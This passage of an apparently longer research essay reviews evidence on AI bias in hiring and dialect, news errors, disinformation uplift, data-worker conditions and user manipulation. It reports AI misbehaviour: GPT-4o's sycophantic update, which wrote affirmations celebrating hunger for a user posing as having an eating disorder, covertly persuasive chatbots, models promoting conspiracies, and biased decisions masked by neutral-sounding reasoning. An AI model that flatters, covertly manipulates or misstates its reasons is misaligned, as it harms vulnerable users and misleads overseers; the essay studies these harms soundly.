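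These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but they are weak evidence about testing budgets. A participant can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a manager with one vacancy has to choose between a virologist and a sociologist. The manager has also probably spent years among colleagues who discuss catastrophic risk, while the participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Executives, officials and funders decide what to test, and they may respond quite differently from people answering surveys online.

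### Sincere belief can crowd out other work too

The company leaders' warnings of September 2026 revived the argument about their motives. Alexander rejects three suspicions about the warnings: that they advertise the product's power, that they distract from harms such as plagiarism and water use, and that they help big companies win rules that exclude competitors. Among other examples, he cites an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, so he had no product with faults to hide.

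In Reason's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, Petti (2026) is hostile to the movement that Alexander defends, but he also thinks its members are sincere. He describes an almost religious belief in superintelligence, shared by people who build AI and people who want to stop them. He thinks this belief leads them to support rules that would keep AI in the hands of a few companies and prevent everyone else from studying it.

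If Petti is right about the rules, they could unintentionally widen the gap. A law that restricted public products and downloadable weights to prevent catastrophe would leave uninvited testers with less to test, and those testers do most of the outside work on bias.

Crowding out doesn't require a plot, so Alexander's strong evidence against a plot doesn't rule it out. An executive who sincerely believes that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity has an excellent reason to spend the next dollar on that danger rather than on the problem of biased hiring, while one who only pretended to believe it would spend just enough to be convincing. Crowding out is therefore more likely if sincere fear governs the companies' testing. Neither Alexander nor Petti gives figures for how much that fear affects budgets.

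### What would tell crowding out from neglect

Companies could answer much of the question by publishing how many people work on each kind of test each year, but they would need to give totals as well as shares. Suppose a company has 50 testers, of whom 40 work on bias and 10 on weapons. If it hires 50 more people to work on weapons, the share working on bias falls from 80% to 40%, although nobody has stopped testing for bias. If it instead moves 20 people from bias to weapons, the share also falls to 40%, but half as many people now test for bias. Only the second case is clearly crowding out. To show crowding out in the first, a critic would need evidence that some of the new posts would otherwise have gone to bias testing.

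Outside researchers might get some of this information without waiting for companies to publish it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of empirical studies of how people in companies do this work. Researchers who interview practitioners could also ask who left the team, what they moved to and whether anyone replaced them.

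A second approach needs no help from companies. Reuel and colleagues have published their data, which give the developer and year of each model. A researcher could use them to measure how each developer's reporting on bias changed after it adopted a safety framework, then compare that with the change over the same period at similar developers that never adopted one. Crowding out would be much more plausible if bias reporting fell only among the adopters, but if it fell equally in both groups, something else was probably responsible. There are few adopters, so only a large difference would be convincing.

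Records of invitations would be more direct evidence about outside testing, because they would show which subjects evaluators proposed, which ones the developer refused and what reason it gave. A refusal because the team testing for weapons risks needed the only available access to the model would be a clear case of crowding out, unlike a refusal on legal advice. If nobody had proposed a test of bias, the lack of one might be due to the evaluators and their funders.

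Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. This could ease the shortage of testers, so it will partly show whether that shortage contributes to the gap. If the companies then ask the auditors to examine bias or the treatment of annotators, the shortage was probably part of the problem. If the auditors have time to spare and the companies still ask them to examine only catastrophic risks, the shortage wasn't part of the problem.

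## Whether outside tests can measure bias, false information and harm to workers

Inviting auditors to examine a harm and giving them time to do it helps only if they can measure that harm. According to the argument from context, tests of a model by itself reveal little about present-day harms. This is mostly wrong for bias, about half right for false information, and almost entirely right for harm to workers.

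### Base systems and society

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists the effects that evaluators can measure in a "base system", which is a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it. This list has the same seven subjects that Reuel and colleagues later looked for in release reports, including bias and the labour of data workers. A second list covers what evaluators can measure only among people and in society, including trust in the media, overreliance on AI output, inequality and effects on jobs.

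Solaiman and colleagues warned that testing a base system gives only narrow insights, but they thought it could still find patterns that would be unacceptable wherever someone used the model. An example would be a model whose output is less favorable to everyone who writes in a certain dialect.

The base-system list also includes data workers' conditions because training data is a component of the system, but nobody can discover those conditions by testing the model.

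A Google DeepMind review of more than 200 safety evaluations, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), found that few covered anything other than text, that several social and ethical risks had no evaluations, and that most evaluations tested the model apart from the setting in which people use it. An earlier paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), had suggested ways to study that setting, such as finding out whether people trust a system more when their friends and colleagues all use it.

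The third gap is smaller than it was. Outsiders have since scored thousands of answers from finished products and tested hiring prompts that include real companies' details. Standard benchmarks have changed less. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test only for known risks, using situations fixed in advance. Most rely on a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones. A pass rate is a poor measure of harm because it leaves out how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

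### Testing for bias with matched prompts

A matched-prompt test changes only one detail of a prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes. Economists first used the idea to test employers, by answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies it to fourteen language models.

The researchers began with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each job, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. They set each model to give its most likely answer, so that random variation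 would not look like bias.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 such pairs. The model selects both candidates in 300 pairs and rejects both in 640. It selects only the White candidate in 40 pairs and only the Black candidate in 20. In total, it selects 340 White candidates (34%) and 320 Black candidates (32%), a gap of 2 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 60 pairs in which it selects only one candidate.

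The oldest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave almost exactly this result. Of 24,024 pairs, it chose only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If the names had made no difference, it would have chosen only the White candidate in roughly 700 pairs, give or take 20, and only the Black candidate in about as many. An earlier field experiment found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

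Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. GPT-3.5 was the only model that clearly favoured men. Most of the later ones favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex.

The study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, so it can't establish how typical that model was of its time. Many of the others are their developers' small, cheap models, though a company screening thousands of applications might well choose one of those. An average near zero could also hide a preference for one group in warehouse jobs and for the other in office jobs. Even so, the study could be done without an invitation, and its estimate was more precise than almost any single employer could produce.

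### Adding the employer's details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence for the argument from context. Karvonen and Marks ran a simple résumé test on models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, with an instruction not to discriminate, and found very little bias. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and in some tests by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instruction not to discriminate, the models now favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%.

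A model can therefore pass a simple test for bias and fail once an employer adds a few ordinary sentences. This is a good reason to distrust a single bias score in a system card, but a weaker reason to leave testing for bias to employers, because Karvonen and Marks added the context themselves from public web pages. An outside tester could do the same for fifty companies and report the range of results. A hospital couldn't use those results to predict its own hiring, but it could learn from them that the model is unreliable.

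Removing names from applications would not have solved the problem, because the models also became biased when a résumé mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, instead of one at Georgetown or Emory. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning, which contained neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap by identifying the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and sex, and setting them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. The gap usually fell below 1%, and always below 2.5%. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

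### A bias that larger models did not lose

Developers know that people test for bias with names, but dialect is a less obvious cue. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In one version of the test, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared, between the two dialects, the probability each model assigned to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer.

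All the models associated African American English with more negative words. In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. No court works like this, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in real decisions.

Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, even though they were less prejudiced when the prompt named African Americans. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made the open stereotypes more favourable but had no clear effect on the hidden ones. A developer that tested only for open prejudice would have concluded that prejudice was declining.

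These models are old now, but later ones have shown the same bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with downloadable weights. They put the same 260 statements into four kinds of English and asked the models to judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both drew more negative adjectives than standard American English. In the tenant test, a negative adjective was about 20% more likely to follow a statement in Nigerian Pidgin. All ten models were biased against African American English when judging roommates.

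The effects were small, however. Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the adjectives changed with a trivial detail, such as whether the person liked red or blue, and dialect had only a modestly larger effect. For roommates who spoke Nigerian Pidgin, the models raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like inconsistency than a stereotype. An AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. The study is good evidence that some dialect bias persists, but it doesn't support the most alarming reading of the 2024 results.

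The amount of bias a test finds also depends on how it presents the text. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English was greater when the models rated both tweets together than when they rated each one alone. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates is making a side-by-side comparison, so a test that scores one text at a time may understate the bias. The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

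*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem for seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, in every model tested. Training may be part of the cause. Developers use reward models to score possible answers, and the main model learns to give answers that score well. According to *Rejected Dialects* (2025), reward models give higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user has written in African American English.

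The argument from context overlooks this kind of bias, which begins in the model before any employer or landlord has written a prompt. Someone who sees only real applications would struggle to notice it, because they don't come in pairs that say the same thing in two dialects. The harm it does depends partly on how often people use dialect when they write to these systems. Few do so in job applications, but a tenant might well do so in a message to a letting agency's chatbot.

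### Scoring answers about the news

Outsiders can study false information under realistic conditions, because a tester with a free account uses much the same product as people who follow the news through a chatbot. The largest such test, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The EBU is an association of public broadcasters.

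In May and June 2025 the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, adding no slant that was missing from the source, and giving enough context.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as evidence and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

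The 45% figure overstates how often the assistants misinformed people, since a true answer can still lack a proper link. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which created more chances for misattribution. The journalists also work for organisations that worry about losing their audience to these products. The 20% figure for inaccuracy is the best single measure of false information here, and it is still high.

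The broadcasters' test can't supply an error rate for a whole product, because the rate depends so much on the question. Leaving sourcing problems aside, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. To estimate how many people an assistant misinforms, a researcher would need to know how many people ask each question. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time on a question that 10,000 people ask, and 1% of the time on a question that 10 million people ask. It would misinform 2,000 people on the first question and 100,000 on the second, even though a test would show a much higher error rate on the first.

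The assistants improved between the BBC's own two rounds of testing, as the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% within a few months. After the second round, the broadcasters said they wanted to repeat the study regularly, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

### News tests in 2026

Later tests are more encouraging overall, but they are smaller and their questions and scoring differ, so their results don't show a trend. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple, and others concerned matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions.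 But some models gave out-of-date information as current, and some described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A voter who gets last year's identification rules might be turned away from a polling station.

Daily testing matters because assistants can search the web, so their answers change even when the model stays the same. A test before release can't cover a law that parliament has not yet passed. For measuring false information, early access is much less useful than permission to keep testing.

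An error rate also doesn't show whether people would have done better without the chatbot. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, compared chatbots with search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they put 30 questions based on false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, as Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

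Thirty questions are too few to rank products, but the result complicates the case against chatbots. Someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may now be less likely to absorb foreign propaganda, even though the chatbot makes mistakes.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots got facts right but handled context badly, in ways that made conspiracy theories look more respectable. A scorer who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss this problem.

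More people now encounter these errors. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The BBC found in 2025 that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, but the trust people report in a survey may not match their behaviour. To measure directly whether users believe what they read, researchers would have to give people true and false answers and see what they remember a week later.

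### Measuring help with deliberate falsehoods

The news tests cover false statements that a chatbot makes to its own user. When someone uses a model to write propaganda aimed at other people, the model's accuracy is irrelevant, and researchers need to know how much the model adds to what that person could already do.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (January 2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose measuring this as "harmful capability uplift". Their proposal covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as misinformation. They want every study to compare people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The uplift is the performance of people with the AI divided by the performance of people without it.

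Suppose volunteers can write 4 convincing false news stories in an hour with ordinary tools and 20 with a model, while the model alone writes 16. The uplift is 20 ÷ 4, or 5. The volunteers and the model together produce only 1.25 times as many convincing stories as the model alone, so the model accounts for most of the output and even an unskilled propagandist could benefit. Testing only whether the model will write a false story would not measure either ratio.

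Researchers can't ask volunteers to run a real disinformation campaign or grow a real virus, so they need a harmless substitute, such as persuading people of a claim about an imaginary town. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking that results on the substitute predict results on similar tasks before anyone relies on them. Even then, using results about an imaginary town to predict effects on a real election would involve some guesswork.

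The uplift ratio also has weaknesses. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, even if only one volunteer in a hundred succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues say an infinite ratio calls for the closest scrutiny, which is sensible for nerve gas but less so for a clumsy hoax. They also suggest planning studies to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. A much smaller uplift could matter for propaganda, because a model that doubled the output of 10,000 propagandists would produce as much extra propaganda as 10,000 new propagandists would.

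The proposal also weakens defenders' contrast between weapons and social harms. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift studies, mostly on weapons, by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found inconsistent methods, missing control groups and samples that were too small. How much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill, tools and persistence, so weapons testers have to account for context too. They have tried to recreate it in experiments, and disinformation testers could do the same.

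### The conditions of data workers

Two companies could train identical models on identical data, one using annotators with good pay and regular breaks, and the other using annotators who read descriptions of child abuse all day without support. No prompt could distinguish the two models, so the argument from context is right that testing the model is useless for this harm, although the missing context is in the developer's supply chain rather than the customer's office.

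An evaluator would need records and interviews instead. Solaiman and colleagues say developers should document who the workers are, what instructions they receive, how they are assessed and what they earn. They also say evaluators should check whether workers who handle traumatic material get regular breaks, a limit on how much they see in a session, immediate support and long-term psychological care. Outsiders can score a company's working conditions against published standards, such as the Fairwork Principles from the Oxford Internet Institute.

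An evaluator who sees only the advertised rate for annotation work can get the wage wrong. Suppose a contractor offers 15 cents for each description, and an annotator completes 60 in an hour. That would be $9 an hour, but if the contractor rejects a fifth of the work without paying for it, the annotator earns $7.20. The developer may not know the rejection rate either, because the contractor keeps that record.

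Outsiders have measured very little of this for particular models. Solaiman and colleagues explain that information is scarce because little regulation protects these workers or requires anyone to document their conditions, companies have an incentive to keep the work cheap and out of sight, and outsourcing obscures who is responsible. The workers know the conditions best, but those with insecure jobs may be afraid to report them.

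A journalist or a union can interview annotators without the developer's help, and that may be the only way to hear from people who distrust their employer. But interviews with twenty volunteers can't establish how common a problem is among thousands of workers. To estimate that, an evaluator needs the full list of workers, or at least of contractors, from which to choose interviewees at random.

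### Effects on jobs

A test can show that a model can do part of a job, such as answering a customer's complaint, but not whether a company will then dismiss people, hire fewer, or ask the same staff to handle more complaints. Those decisions depend on wages, demand, contracts and managers. Solaiman and colleagues therefore put effects on jobs among the impacts on people and society, and note that few general evaluations exist for such long-term effects.

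Economists could study what happened after companies adopted AI. Suppose firms that introduced a chatbot cut their customer-service staff by 12% in a year, while similar firms without one cut theirs by 9%. The chatbot might explain the 3-percentage-point difference, or firms already planning cuts might have been the most likely to buy one. The researcher would therefore want to compare staffing trends in both groups before the purchase.

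Such a study needs employment records, which governments and payroll companies hold, and information, some of it held by developers, about which firms use AI for which tasks. Even a perfect result would seldom apply to a single model. If a call centre switches from Claude to GPT and later dismisses half its staff, the dismissals can't be clearly attributed to either model. This is a subject for labour statisticians, and adding it to a frontier audit would achieve little unless the audit gave them usage data.

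### What an invitation would have supplied

Early access to a model, which is what invited testers usually get, is rarely what these studies lacked.

| What outsiders want to measure | What they lacked | Would an invitation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in answers to matched prompts | Nothing essential, though early access would allow repairs before release | Yes, but testers can manage without one |
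| Causes of bias inside a closed model | Word probabilities, internal activity and reward models | Yes, if it included more than a chat interface |
| Bias in a particular employer's hiring | The vendor's prompts and the employer's records | No, because the developer doesn't hold the hiring records |
| How many people get false answers | Usage logs | Only if it covered the product after release |
| Whether people believe false answers | Test subjects | No, but testers can recruit them |
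| Help with disinformation | Test subjects, and a model without safeguards | It would supply the model but not the subjects |
| Data workers' conditions | Company and contractors' records, and safe ways to interview workers | Only if it covered the supply chain |
| Effects on jobs | Usage data matched with employment records | It would supply the usage data at most |

Ordinary access has already limited published research on bias. Hofmann and colleagues had to change their method for some of the GPT-4 experiments because OpenAI's interface did not let them see the probabilities of all the words they wanted to compare. Abdullah and Orji used only models with downloadable weights. Kondapally and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking for ratings from 1 to 5, but such ratings can hide small differences that the probabilities would reveal. A developer could easily let chosen researchers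 see these probabilities.

Usage logs are harder to share because they contain private conversations. A developer could instead count internally how often users ask about voting rules or a breaking news story, and give outsiders only the totals. The outsiders could then test the most common questions from an ordinary account, which would make the error rates they measure far more informative.

A developer may not have records about data workers, but it does have a contract with the company that employs them. It could make access for an independent inspector a condition of that contract, as a clothing company can with a factory.

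## Manipulation of users and emotional dependence

Manipulation does not fit the division of labour that defenders of narrow testing propose, which leaves present-day harms to the vendors, employers and regulators who see a model in use. When a lonely person confides in ChatGPT, no hospital or software vendor stands between them and the model, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the product. The harm is happening now, usually to one person at a time, and much of it comes from the model's own behaviour. But manipulation also appears on some lists of severe risks, including those in the EU's code of practice and the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA.

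The word "manipulation" covers three problems that call for different tests. Someone can use a model to persuade the public, for example to turn voters against a tax. A model can also flatter its users without anyone intending it to, which is called sycophancy. And a user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and in the worst cases the chatbot also reinforces the user's delusions.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. A chatbot that explains what a tax would pay for is persuading a voter, but it is manipulating the voter if it invents a deadline to hurry them.

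### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Several reward signals score the model's answers during training, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

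A simplified example shows how giving more weight to users' approval can favor flattery. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.63, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer does, at 0.75 to 0.60.

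OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some employees who chatted with the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results with users.

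The trial with users was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new training signal. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably reward it again in the trial. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a 2026 paper, describes supporting research which found that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them.

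OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some of the flattery was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

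Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly. It planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates. By August 2026 it was publishing its own evaluations of mental-health conversations.

The episode is good evidence that a company can easily overlook a harm it isn't required to test for. The uneasy employees had only their impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. A failing score on a sycophancy test with a fixed threshold would have been harder to dismiss, and such a test can take little effort. For example, a tester can ask a model to judge the same essay twice, claiming first to love it and then to hate it, and see whether the verdict changes.

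But the episode doesn't show that outside testers would have prevented the release. OpenAI's staff noticed a problem and the company overruled them, as it could have overruled invited testers. OpenAI also thought the change was subtle and did not announce it in advance. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so outsiders who tested only new models would have missed most of what users experienced.

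### Persuading people better than champion debaters do

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. AISI has since helped produce some of the strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that AISI funded and ran with academics from Oxford and elsewhere. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

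The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also outperformed every other group of people, including professional fundraisers.

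Speed explains much of this advantage. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the slower version made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and volunteers mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. This makes Simon's distinction harder to apply, because people can't properly inspect reasons that arrive this quickly.

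In the fourth experiment, each volunteer could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes in a policy conversation, which is more attention than most voters give a campaign.

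### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Political persuasion by chatbots would be more worrying if users didn't notice it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

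Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a political argument.

This is the most reassuring evidence so far about assistants that people choose for their own purposes. But the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, so the small effect may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The result is also less reassuring about campaigns that contact voters first. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations.

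A small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. If 30 million voters used a chatbot that covertly opposed a policy, a shift of one percentage point would change the views of 300,000 of them. That might decide a close referendum, although whoever controlled the chatbot would have to keep the scheme secret for weeks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive outside studies, signs of it should have appeared by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. The lack of such signs is evidence against very large effects, but weaker evidence against small or temporary ones, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movement in opinion polls.

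### What a persuasion score leaves out

Academics can already compare developers' models without being invited by them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

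A model that explains evidence clearly will score well on persuasion and may leave people better informed, so this ranking doesn't mean that Claude is the most dangerous. To assess the danger, testers also need to know whether a model will argue for something false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. Several leading models could strengthen belief in the theories as well as weaken it. But telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

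Testers can use the refusals to measure part of the danger quickly. Anyone with an account can ask a new model to promote fifty conspiracy theories and count how often it agrees. Testers need to recruit volunteers only to find out how convincing the model is when it does agree.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Emotional dependence takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

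People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers accounted for where they started on these measures. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The study also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

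The random assignment gives firmer evidence about how the product's design affects users. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but the benefit disappeared with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A tester who measured only loneliness or only dependence could easily misjudge a product.

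Fang and colleagues published these results a month before the sycophantic update to the same model, and four of the researchers worked for OpenAI. In its account of the update, the company admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. No rule required anyone to use the company's expertise on the problem.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers, mostly from AISI and Oxford, made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm, talkative and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

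Participants who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot reported more sadness when conversations ended than those who used a cold version, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt better understood, by about 10 points, and relied on the chatbot a little more. They found it 11 points more engaging than the other group did in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The month of conversations brought no detectable benefit to participants' mental or social health.

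The differences are modest, and sadness at the end of a chat is much milder than addiction. The comparison is also with unusually cold chatbots, so the differences from an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller. Still, the fading enjoyment helps explain the April 2025 mistake. A company that surveys people after a single conversation will overestimate how much they will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later and miss their growing attachment.

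Real companion apps may affect people more strongly, but the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. The study linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with other people and lower well-being. The researchers could not randomly assign anyone to a year of companionship. They adjusted statistically for dropouts, but this cannot fully replace the missing answers.

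### Delusions, which a trial can't safely produce

No ethics committee would let researchers encourage a delusion to see whether it grew, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Kashmir Hill, for example, reported in the New York Times on people whose conversations with a chatbot sent them "spiraling". Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update. Such cases show that the harm deserves attention, but not how common it is or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

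Even an ethical trial would probably be too small. Suppose a chatbot seriously worsens the delusions of one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 people would have only about an 18% chance of including one such user. Among 500 million weekly users, there would be 50,000 such people. The developer's conversation records are therefore a much better place to look, provided someone can search them without exposing users' private lives.

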